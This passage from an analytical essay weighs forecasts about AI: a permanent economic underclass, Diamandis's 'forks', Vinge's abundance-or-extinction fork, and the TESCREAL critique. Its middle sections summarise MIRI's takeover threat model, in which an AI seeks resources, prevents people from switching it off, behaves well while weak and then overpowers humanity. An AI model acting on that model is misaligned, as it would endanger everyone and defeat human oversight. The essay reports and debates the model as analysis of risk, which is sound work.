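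Other observers think the phrase mostly expresses anxiety about status. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the people spreading it are well-off tech workers, not the poor, and that they fear being merely comfortable in a world that belongs to oligarchs. City Journal agrees and adds that engineers in San Francisco walk past homeless addicts on their way to work, so they can easily picture destitution. This plausibly explains why the joke spread where it did, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

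### The argument in five premises

Without the joke, the argument runs like this:

1. AI can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can.
2. Income then goes to the owners of capital, meaning chips, robots, companies and land.
3. Ownership positions freeze, because nobody can build a fortune by working.
4. Governments do not redistribute enough to change the outcome.
5. All this happens before people can adapt.

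The list of premises does not include an intelligence explosion. Fifty years of ordinary progress could make the first four true, and only the fifth requires rapid progress. Automated AI research would matter mainly because it could bring these changes about sooner.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander gives the reasoning behind the third premise. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, people can no longer move up by starting a business. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. A family that starts with a thousand times as much wealth as its neighbours will still have a thousand times as much, however rich everyone becomes.

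### A wage with a ceiling

An example shows how the first premise could affect pay. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI system can do the same work equally well. Having the AI do an hour of the bookkeeper's work costs $120 at first, and the cost halves every year. Employers can buy as much AI as they want, so none will pay a person more than the AI costs for the same work.

| Year | Cost of AI for an hour of the bookkeeper's work | Bookkeeper's hourly wage |
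|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 | $30 |
| 1 | $60 | $30 |
| 2 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 | $15 | $15 |
| 4 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The bookkeeper's wage holds steady for two years and then halves every year, so stable pay is poor evidence that a job is safe. Low wages delay the effect. Sun quotes a Chinese internet user who says that replacing someone on 3,000 yuan a month with AI would be unprofitable. That wage is roughly $2.50 an hour, and the machine in the table would not cost less than that until year 6.

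The result changes if AI can do only part of the job. Suppose a set of accounts takes ten hours and costs the client $300, and by year 4 AI can do eight hours of that work for $60. If only one bookkeeper can do the other two hours, she could charge up to $240 for them, or $120 an hour. With many competing bookkeepers, the wage stays at $30 an hour and the price of the accounts falls to $120. But each set now needs a fifth as much human work, so bookkeepers keep all their hours only if clients buy five times as many accounts. That seems unlikely for bookkeeping, since a firm needs its books done only once, and more likely for software.

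The bookkeeper could also move to work that customers want a person to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that society could employ far more teachers and nurses and pay them much more. Sun doubts that the market would do this. When her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked to Claude instead. And if millions of displaced office workers all become tutors and carers, they may push down wages in those jobs too.

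Cheaper goods would make up for some of the lost pay. If half of the bookkeeper's budget goes on things that AI makes 90 percent cheaper, and the other half on things such as housing whose prices stay the same, what used to cost $30 would cost $16.50. The year 3 wage of $15 would buy 91 percent of the old standard of living, but the year 4 wage would buy only 45 percent.

Taxes could close the gap. By year 4 the machine saves $22.50 on each hour of work. If its owner keeps the saving, a 40 percent tax on it would raise $9 for the bookkeeper, exactly enough to restore the old standard of living. If competition has passed the saving on to customers, there is less profit to tax, but more prices will have fallen.

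### When capital no longer needs workers

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give the best economic case for the second and third premises. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable. Owners of capital have received between 20 and 40 percent of income in developed countries, although their share has recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, in the United States at least, capital is a poor substitute for labour.

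Full automation would remove this correction. As long as machines need workers, doubling the number of machines cuts what each one earns by more than half, so their owners earn less in total. Once robots can run other robots, doubling their number cuts what each one earns by less than half, so the owners' total income rises, and it can keep rising until they receive almost all income.

Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Poorer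 families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute little to the production of chips or robots.

Trammell and Patel do not think people's wealth rankings would stay fixed. Suppose two people start with equal capital that earns 30 percent a year, and one reinvests all the income while the other reinvests half. After 20 years, the first has almost twelve times as much as the second. Anyone who starts with nothing and can't earn a wage still has nothing. So rankings among owners could change a great deal while the divide between owners and everyone else remained.

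Private markets make it harder for ordinary savers to become owners in time. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* points out that Google was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004, so public shareholders received nearly all of the rise to $4 trillion. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. To grow by the same multiple as Google, it would have to be worth around $300 trillion.

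The gap between countries could widen too. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If nobody needs those workers, poor countries can no longer catch up this way.

All of this depends on the first premise. Trammell and Patel assume that machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. They say that absolute wages might still be very high. Their argument about what would follow from full automation is convincing, but they give no date for it, so it gives no basis for estimating how long workers have before it happens.

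### Replies from economists and optimists

Economists disagree about whether that condition will ever hold. David Autor of MIT, whom Sun cites, argues that new industries will keep appearing to meet new wants, as the ones that employ flight attendants and software salespeople did. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia and Anthropic's research institute, thinks no job is safe in the long run if AI becomes better than people at everything. The investment firm a16z argues that cheaper goods lead people to buy more of them, which creates more work. Sun replies that more demand for software means more demand for programmers only as long as people still have to write it. That is correct, so past growth in jobs can't settle the matter.

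Kantrowitz (2026) argues in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?* that anyone with an idea could also use tools powerful enough to make their owners so rich. He calls the underclass theory far too pessimistic about human initiative. His argument works for the next few years, when a person with a good idea and an AI subscription can do what used to take a team. It is weaker against the full argument, because if AI is also better than people at having ideas, everyone has the same tool and the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most computing power.

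The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, quoted by Sun, writes that most economists accept that technology can cause problems in the short run, but rarely note that "the short run can be a lifetime." A 50-year-old customer service agent could lose a career even if Autor is right about the next generation. That would be a serious harm, but it would not amount to a permanent underclass.

### Would governments let it happen?

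Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the fourth premise, arguing that law and democracy do not merely serve the owners of capital. A share in a company is a claim that courts will enforce, and legislatures can change what it is worth after tax.

Very little redistribution might be enough to prevent poverty. If automation made the economy ten times larger, a government that took a tenth of all income and shared it equally would give each person today's average income, though inequality would still be enormous. Trammell and Patel's economics therefore supports the prediction of an "underclass" in the sense that most people would fall extremely far behind the owners. They would be destitute only if governments also failed to redistribute even this small share of income.

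Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But investors can move capital abroad, and faster growth lets them shift it sooner. If capital earns 5 percent a year, investors who send all new investment to a low-tax country need around a decade to build up twice as much there as in a high-tax one, but at 100 percent they need less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital that many countries enforce together, and concede that countries may find it harder to agree on one.

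Amodei fears that voters would lose their influence. He told Axios in 2025 that democracy depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". Trammell and Patel answer that people can also have power because they can cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. This is the weakest part of their essay because, as one reader objected in the comments, such a threat would give governments a strong reason to control the population rather than share wealth with it.

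For now, voters have both votes and jobs. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 79 percent worry that the government has no plan to protect workers. A federal jobs guarantee polls well, but a universal basic income does not. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital and a 32-hour week, though it would not tell Sun which bills it supported. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Altman now favours giving people access to computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute", while Musk wants the government to send out "universal HIGH INCOME" checks. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares that could send tens of billions of dollars to charity, according to Fortune (2026). Because charity leaves the decision with the owners, it would reduce the split but not end it.

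Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* accepts that AI will replace workers but denies that shares in AI companies would save anyone. Borretti argues that governments respect property today partly because people who fear confiscation stop working and investing, whereas an obedient AI would keep working regardless. In a war, a government could seize the companies overnight, and the owners would have no army and nothing the government needed. He expects officials to lose power too, since a state that waits for human decisions would lose to one that doesn't. The LessWrong forum post *against the permanent underclass* agrees that grabbing wealth now would not keep people safe.

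Borretti rightly points out that the joke about months assumes ordinary people will lose all their power while the property rights of a few thousand shareholders survive. A state strong enough to take every share in an AI company could also give every citizen one. His argument makes both the owners' position and the underclass look less permanent. He also concedes that people might keep some work even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be more valuable doing other work. That would protect wages only while computing power was too scarce for AI to do all the work.

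### Mobility and the labour market so far

Upward mobility was declining in the United States before AI had much effect on it. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman describe a class of people who are in the top tenth for wages, capital income and total income. They make up about 3 percent of Americans, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans. The American share has risen since the early 1980s, along with inequality, while children's chances of moving up have fallen.

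Those trends could share a cause without causing one another. Still, they suggest that AI would disrupt a society where top positions are already hard to reach. AI would also affect this class unevenly. A highly paid lawyer with large investments might lose their salary but keep their investments, while a lawyer with student debt would lose their only way to acquire any.

The employment figures for 2026 are mixed. Sun, like Garicano, sees employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and she names software engineering and customer service. The payments company Block dismissed nearly half its staff in March, and its share price jumped 25 percent. City Journal notes that companies may be correcting for overhiring when interest rates were low, and that unemployment among graduates is around 5 percent, slightly higher than in 2023 but within the normal range.

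Call centres are a better test, because language models can already do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and had since fallen 5.3 percent. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that the firm studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The industry in the Philippines says it added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

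At that pace, global call centre employment would take about 35 years to halve, long enough for most of today's staff to retire. The lower pay of those who leave fits the underclass forecast better than the job losses do. But the bookkeeper's wage also held steady until the machine became cheaper, so a slow start does not rule out a sharp fall later. If wages fell across many exposed occupations at once, including for people who kept their jobs, that would be much stronger evidence that machines have begun to cap pay.

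### Diamandis's five forks

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions, predicts a different kind of split. In *Humanity Is About to "Fork"*, published in his newsletter Metatrends, he writes that people's choices over the next five years will decide which branch of humanity they join. He calls this split speciation and expects it to happen five times.

| Fork | Diamandis's timing | What it requires |
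|---|---|---|
| People who create with AI or only consume | already under way | existing AI tools |
| People who accept or refuse life extension | 2033, following Kurzweil | medicine that adds more than a year of life expectancy per year |
| People with or without a fast link from brain to computer | mid-2030s, following Kurzweil | safe implants and a far better understanding of the brain |
| People who leave Earth or stay | within our lifetimes | cheap rockets and habitats that can support themselves |
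| People who upload their minds or stay biological | no fixed date | a way to copy a working human brain |

None of these requires an intelligence explosion in principle. Rockets and brain implants could improve through ordinary engineering, and people can already choose between building software and watching television. Fast AI progress mainly affects how soon the changes would come. Life extension by 2033 would require biology to advance even faster than Amodei expects, since he allows five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

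An intelligence explosion would undermine the first split, between creators and consumers. If AI became better than people at inventing products and running companies, creators would have little advantage over consumers. Even without an explosion, late starters may catch up, because each new generation of tools takes less skill to use.

"Speciation" is also the wrong word for most of the list. Diamandis himself says the last such split in the human line happened at least 500,000 years ago, through long isolation. Settlers on Mars might eventually become that isolated, but people who start companies will continue to have children with people who watch Netflix.

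He differs most from those who fear a permanent underclass because he presents the forks as choices. But a person who can't afford gene therapy or a brain implant hasn't chosen to go without it. If those treatments are expensive and wages have collapsed, his second and third forks would divide people by what they own, and owners would live longer and think better than everyone else. If the treatments become as cheap as vaccines, people would have a real choice.

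## The claim that only two futures are possible

Diamandis's forks would leave people living very different lives in the same world. The other kind of bifurcation leads everyone to either abundance or extinction, and on this view, what people do in the next few years will determine which.

### Vinge's Fork

The political scientist Henry Farrell calls this choice "Vinge's Fork". In his 2023 Economist essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he argues that Silicon Valley's optimists and pessimists both took their picture of the future from Vinge. They agree that superintelligence is coming and will determine what becomes of humanity. They differ only on whether it will bring immortality, as Kurzweil expected, or extinction, as Yudkowsky came to fear.

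The history of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, fits this account. According to MIRI, he and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now wants AI development to stop until researchers solve the *alignment* problem, which is how to make such an AI pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky could change sides without changing his mind about how powerful the technology would be. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky still shares many of the optimists' hopes, including perfect health and immortality.

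Vinge himself was less sure that the outcomes divide neatly into two. In the best future he could imagine, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. But a mind that lives forever has to keep growing, and he doubted it would feel much kinship with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

### The case for each outcome

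*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, makes the case for abundance. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it indefinitely, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He wants advances in intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until both are almost free and all physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He believes that an "intelligence takeoff" is close, and that the world could easily hold 50 billion people. He also argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder.

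Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The reasoning in MIRI's *The Problem* has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level, because computers that can do a task at all soon do it far better than people.
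2. To complete long projects in a changing world, an AI has to keep pursuing its objective whenever something gets in the way.
3. Developers train AI without understanding its inner workings, so they can't reliably choose that objective.
4. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources, and without people who might switch the AI off.
5. An AI with far better technology would win the resulting conflict.

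An AI could wipe out humanity without hating anyone, just as builders clear the crabgrass from a construction site without having anything against it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

Andreessen and MIRI expect different kinds of machine as well as different outcomes, and Farrell's image of a fork tends to hide this. Both discuss the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with others. Andreessen says the principle guarantees high employment at any level of technology. MIRI replies that it fails once one side gains more by overpowering the other than by trading, and points to what happened to horses after the invention of the car. MIRI is right that the principle assumes both sides keep what they own. But Andreessen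 sees AI as a "universal problem solver" that works for people, and a tool has no reason to overpower its owner.

The fourth of MIRI's steps falls far short of extinction. In the comments on Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI*, Yudkowsky writes that an AI might have thousands of small desires, most of them easy to satisfy, but that if even a tenth of them could absorb unlimited resources, nothing would be left for people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak answers that no AI can foresee everything, so a prudent one would preserve other species in case they proved useful. If Barak is right, some people might survive, but they would not be in charge, and that future would lie between abundance and extinction.

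Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI.

### Why there might be no middle

Most technologies have had mixed results, so the claim needs a reason why this one would not. One reason is that power compounds, and a small early advantage could become permanent. Whether it does depends on the type of growth. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, both follow the same curve, and the leader's next doubling takes 12 months. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's:

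| Month | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 23.9 | 1.19 | 31 |

With steady exponential growth, the leader is always 19 percent ahead. If progress slows, as it does when *r* is 0.5, the ratio between the leader and the follower falls towards 1 and the lead hardly matters. The ratio keeps growing only in an explosion, and even then most of the gap opens in the last few weeks.

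A one-time jump in the pace of progress could also widen the gap. Davidson and Houlden expect automated research to speed up software progress about eightfold at first. A doubling that used to take 12 months would then take six weeks, so a three-month lead would amount to two doublings, a fourfold advantage. Once the rival had automated its own research, the leader's advantage would stay fourfold unless progress kept accelerating. The rival could also narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

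If several firms and countries stay within months of each other, one of them can gain a decisive lead only if takeoff is very fast or it manages to sabotage the rest. MIRI compares a war against superintelligence to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. At the very least, it expects the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal 2,500 years of human thought, though MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because tests take time. At ten times human speed, the same lead would equal two and a half years. The leader would also have to turn its ideas into weapons or factories before its rivals caught up.

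A close race doesn't reassure MIRI, which doesn't expect any developer to control the superintelligence it builds. More developers mean more chances of disaster. If five developers each ran an independent 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41 percent. But if the AI that escaped control were only slightly ahead of the others, people with systems nearly as good might contain it, provided that their own systems had not failed in the same way.

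The best argument that only two futures are possible is that if people lost control to an AI, they could never regain it. Extinction would be permanent, and the rule of an AI that could stop anyone from switching it off might be too. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with such an AI could kill them.

This argument depends on a sharp threshold. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describes a "soft takeoff" that takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end. In that case, AI would probably cause smaller accidents first, and people could respond. MIRI answers that good behaviour at that stage would prove little, because an AI too weak to take over would do best to act nice and wait.

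Unlike extinction, abundance can end. A rich society with a 1 percent risk of destruction each year would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The next few years could therefore make abundance permanent only if they also produced some power able to prevent every later disaster. Whoever held that power would have enormous authority over everyone else, and few people would describe that outcome simply as abundance.

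### Can anyone stay off the fork?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This reasoning works if the winner of the race survives. A government that values winning twice as much as a world without superintelligence should prefer winning to a joint halt only if it has a better than even chance of surviving the win. Governments that accepted MIRI's estimate would all prefer the halt, though each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Vinge's argument is stronger for the steps leading to superintelligence, since each new model is useful to its maker and nobody knows which one will be too dangerous. He also wrote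 that people can influence how the transition begins, though, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge may not be obvious.

Noah Smith made a new version of the argument in November 2026. He argued that if an explosion begins at some level of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would require a complete halt. Smith thinks the world could agree to slow down if people were frightened enough, but not to stop, and that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

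His arithmetic is right, but it leaves out what people might do with the extra time. If researchers need eight years to learn how to control superintelligence and the threshold is five years away, they will be too late, but halving the pace would give them ten years. If they need fifty, the delay would achieve almost nothing. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations, so it shares Smith's low opinion of short delays but calls for the worldwide halt that he considers impossible. Smith's point about safety research concerns the period after the explosion starts, but a delay adds time before it.

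Delay would also lead to deaths, as Andreessen insists. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, postponing it by a year would lead to 10 million deaths, or 0.125 percent of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who thinks there is even a few percent of risk to remove should find that threshold low, but someone who puts the risk near zero will see only the deaths caused by delay.

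History offers some examples of restraint. Andreessen complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, and that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants President Nixon called for in 1973. If so, competition does not always prevent restraint. But a country without nuclear power could burn coal, so it lost fairly little by holding back. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel because they confer a real military advantage, and treaties and inspections have slowed their spread without abolishing them. In an interview with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, Clearer Thinking also mentions chemical weapons and germline engineering, which makes inheritable changes to human genes.

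These cases show that a useful technology does not always spread freely. They are weaker evidence that governments could stop advanced AI, since the rewards would be larger. Aaronson and Barak point out that, unlike a nuclear bomb, a dangerous AI might need no exotic materials, only a few billion dollars. MIRI would address this by tracking the computer hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites.

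### The futures in between

Aaronson and Barak describe five possible worlds, which differ both in how far AI gets and in how people fare:

| World | How far AI gets | How people fare |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | it stalls, or costs too much for most jobs | modest gains, as with nuclear power |
| Futurama | it matches the Industrial Revolution in scale but remains a tool | mostly well, with less poverty |
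| AI-Dystopia | as in Futurama | mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | it improves itself without human data or hardware | AIs look after them like benevolent gods |
| Paperclipalypse | as in Singularia | extinction |

The two-futures claim covers only the last two rows. Futurama and AI-Dystopia start from much the same technology, so the difference between them is largely political. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a world Futurama while others living in it call it AI-Dystopia. They deliberately chose extreme cases and allow for mixtures. A commenter on LessWrong's *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* objects that examples so far apart make the categories look more distinct than they are.

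The worlds also call for different policies. To keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak would use antitrust law and open science to spread control of AI widely. But if Paperclipalypse were close, giving more people the means to build advanced AI would be reckless.

AI has advanced a good deal since they wrote, and it now proves hard theorems, which was part of their description of Futurama. AI-Fizzle is still possible, but only if progress stalls outside mathematics and code or the systems remain too expensive for most work. Aaronson has since moved towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and he admits in a blog post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he failed to see as far ahead as they did.

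In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9 percent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 percent and Singularia 18.3 percent. That leaves 25.5 percent for everything else, so Singularia and Paperclipalypse together have at most 44 percent, and most of the probability falls on the outcomes between them. However, the question opened in January 2024, before AI's recent successes in mathematics, and forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction because nobody would be around to reward them.

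A middle future could also come about without superintelligence. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* considers Kurzweil's predicted merger of people with machines, a utopia of total automation, and a world of AI agents that do useful jobs. The article judges the merger and the utopia unlikely, partly because language models make things up and seem far from general intelligence. Those technical doubts look weaker after the results of 2026, but they don't affect the article's main concern, which is that organisations could hand over one decision after another to software that allows no exceptions, until people who don't fit the rules lose access to services and nobody is responsible.

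Much of the evidence for this drift is mundane, such as chatbots that keep customers from reaching a human. Bad customer service is far from the "human subjugation" the article warns of, and a law guaranteeing the right to appeal to a person could reverse much of the damage. But if the drift continued, people might lose control without facing a single moment of choice.

Even Vinge considered more than two futures. His *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) returns to his earlier scenario in which powerful computers never develop minds. The world might then return to a nuclear stand-off, enjoy a long golden age, or go through repeated collapses and recoveries. He found the collapses much more plausible than the golden age, though he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) goes further and dates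 the singularity to the Industrial Revolution. It groups AI with markets and bureaucracies, which people also built without fully understanding them, and which solved some problems while creating others.

### When two futures are enough

Listing many intermediate futures does not make them likely. *(M)ending the World*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compares superintelligence to a button with a tiny chance of saving the world and an equally tiny chance of ending it. Most of the probability then lies in between, but only because the example assumes that both chances are tiny, which is the point in dispute. MIRI makes a similar mistake in the other direction when it treats possible AI goals as lottery tickets, most of which lose. Developers do not draw goals at random, so the share of bad goals matters less than how training selects among all the possible ones.

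Survival is a yes-or-no question. Reducing the possibilities to two futures is fair for someone deciding whether to switch on a system that could kill everyone, because whether people survive matters much more than what kind of world the survivors live in. It is also fair for anyone who has independent reasons to expect a very fast takeoff and an AI that nobody can stop.

The two-futures picture becomes a false dilemma when "abundance" replaces "survival". If a safety measure cuts the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 10 percent, the ten percentage points are spread across all the futures in which people survive, including AI-Dystopia and the committee rule in AI 2027's better ending.

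According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the journalist Ezra Klein divides the possibilities differently, with AI 2027 on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion on the other. This is an improvement because it allows that superintelligence may not be imminent. But it leaves out a world in which AI research advances quickly while hospitals and building sites change slowly, and much of the evidence from 2026 fits that world at least as well as either of Klein's.

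## The charge that this is ideology or faith

People in Silicon Valley tend to describe the future as either heaven or hell, though much of the evidence fits something in between. Some critics trace this tendency to a small movement that hoped to remake the human species. The movement adopted the idea of the singularity decades ago, and people close to it later founded or funded several of the leading AI companies.

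### From a mailing list to the AI companies

Predictions of runaway progress are older than the computer. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

The movement dates from 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. It was the first organised group of modern *transhumanists*, who want people to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians believed intelligence and order could grow for ever, and trusted free markets more than governments. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to this early circle, which had its own mailing list. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*,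 an extropian named Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for people who believed a singularity was coming.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was originally called the Singularity Institute. Its Singularity Summits, which ran from 2006 to 2012, helped launch DeepMind. After the 2010 summit, Hassabis went to a party at the home of the investor Peter Thiel, hoping to raise money. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he had prepared for a year. He caught Thiel's interest by talking about the chess bishop and knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested.

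Two younger communities grew up alongside the older ones. Rationalists, who have gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong since 2009, try to reason better, and many of them concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about. Effective altruists, whose first centre opened in Oxford in 2011, try to calculate how to do the most good. They started with global poverty, but many came to think that preventing an AI disaster would do more. Globaia and Business Insider give these figures for money from people linked to one or more of these circles:

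| Recipient | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Thiel | more than $1.6 million |
| DeepMind | Thiel | about $2.25 million |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Musk, Thiel, Altman and others | $1 billion pledged |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder | $30 million |
| Anthropic, first year | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | $500 million |

Some of the other links are weaker than they look. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. It names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among DeepMind's early backers, but Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

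Ordinary technology companies later spent far more than the movement had. Google paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly reached $10 billion in 2023. The movement's money mattered most in the early years, when most researchers avoided the subject of general intelligence.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of these circles, named the whole cluster TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want minds to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

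In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies form a single tradition, which largely explains why companies are trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the tradition to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that the old prejudices about race, class and disability are still widespread in it.

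Their evidence for continuity includes shared ideas as well as members and funders. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) points out that Bostrom's list of threats to humanity's future included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropian mailing list. Bostrom apologised for using a slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw what he said about race and intelligence.

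In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a whole creed. Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that insiders rarely state. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to stop AI research, but both expect AI to shape the future and think that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but that shared belief doesn't make them one party.

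Torres's own article shows how this happens. Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. By the second definition, an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and gives only to malaria charities might qualify. Thiel's career is another reason not to infer beliefs from connections. He helped fund Yudkowsky's early work, but according to Gizmodo, he said in a September 2025 talk that the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". Vilaça (2026), replying to a different article by Torres, complains that it reduces transhumanism to two texts by Bostrom.

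The argument from ancestry has a more basic weakness, which is that an idea's origins don't make it wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered regression, the statistical method that METR uses to fit lines to its data, and that doesn't invalidate METR's results. Ancestry would matter if the old prejudices still affected the work. They might, for example, affect how companies define intelligence or decide whom their products should serve, but showing that takes evidence about the companies today. The aims have also changed. Tech Policy Press notes that eugenicists wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, whereas transhumanists such as Thiel apparently want to create a new species.

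Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on the history, is that engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but a system meant to do everything has no such standard. Meta advertised its model Galactica for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and more, then withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. The lack of a standard is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AGI will be safe, but it has no bearing on how soon AGI will arrive.

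Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, whatever their philosophy. This is true when the risk is large, but not when it is tiny. In the earlier example of a delay that leads to 10 million deaths, only people alive today counted, so the delay had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points to be justified. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If they all count, a cut of one part in 10⁵¹ is enough. Someone who expects the delay to remove several percentage points of risk would find it justified either way, but someone who expects it to remove one in a billion would find it justified only if future people count.

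### Torres on human replacement

On October 5, 2026, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, so Musk seems to be describing humanity as a step on the way to machines. Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace people, and Dean Ball understood it in much the same way.

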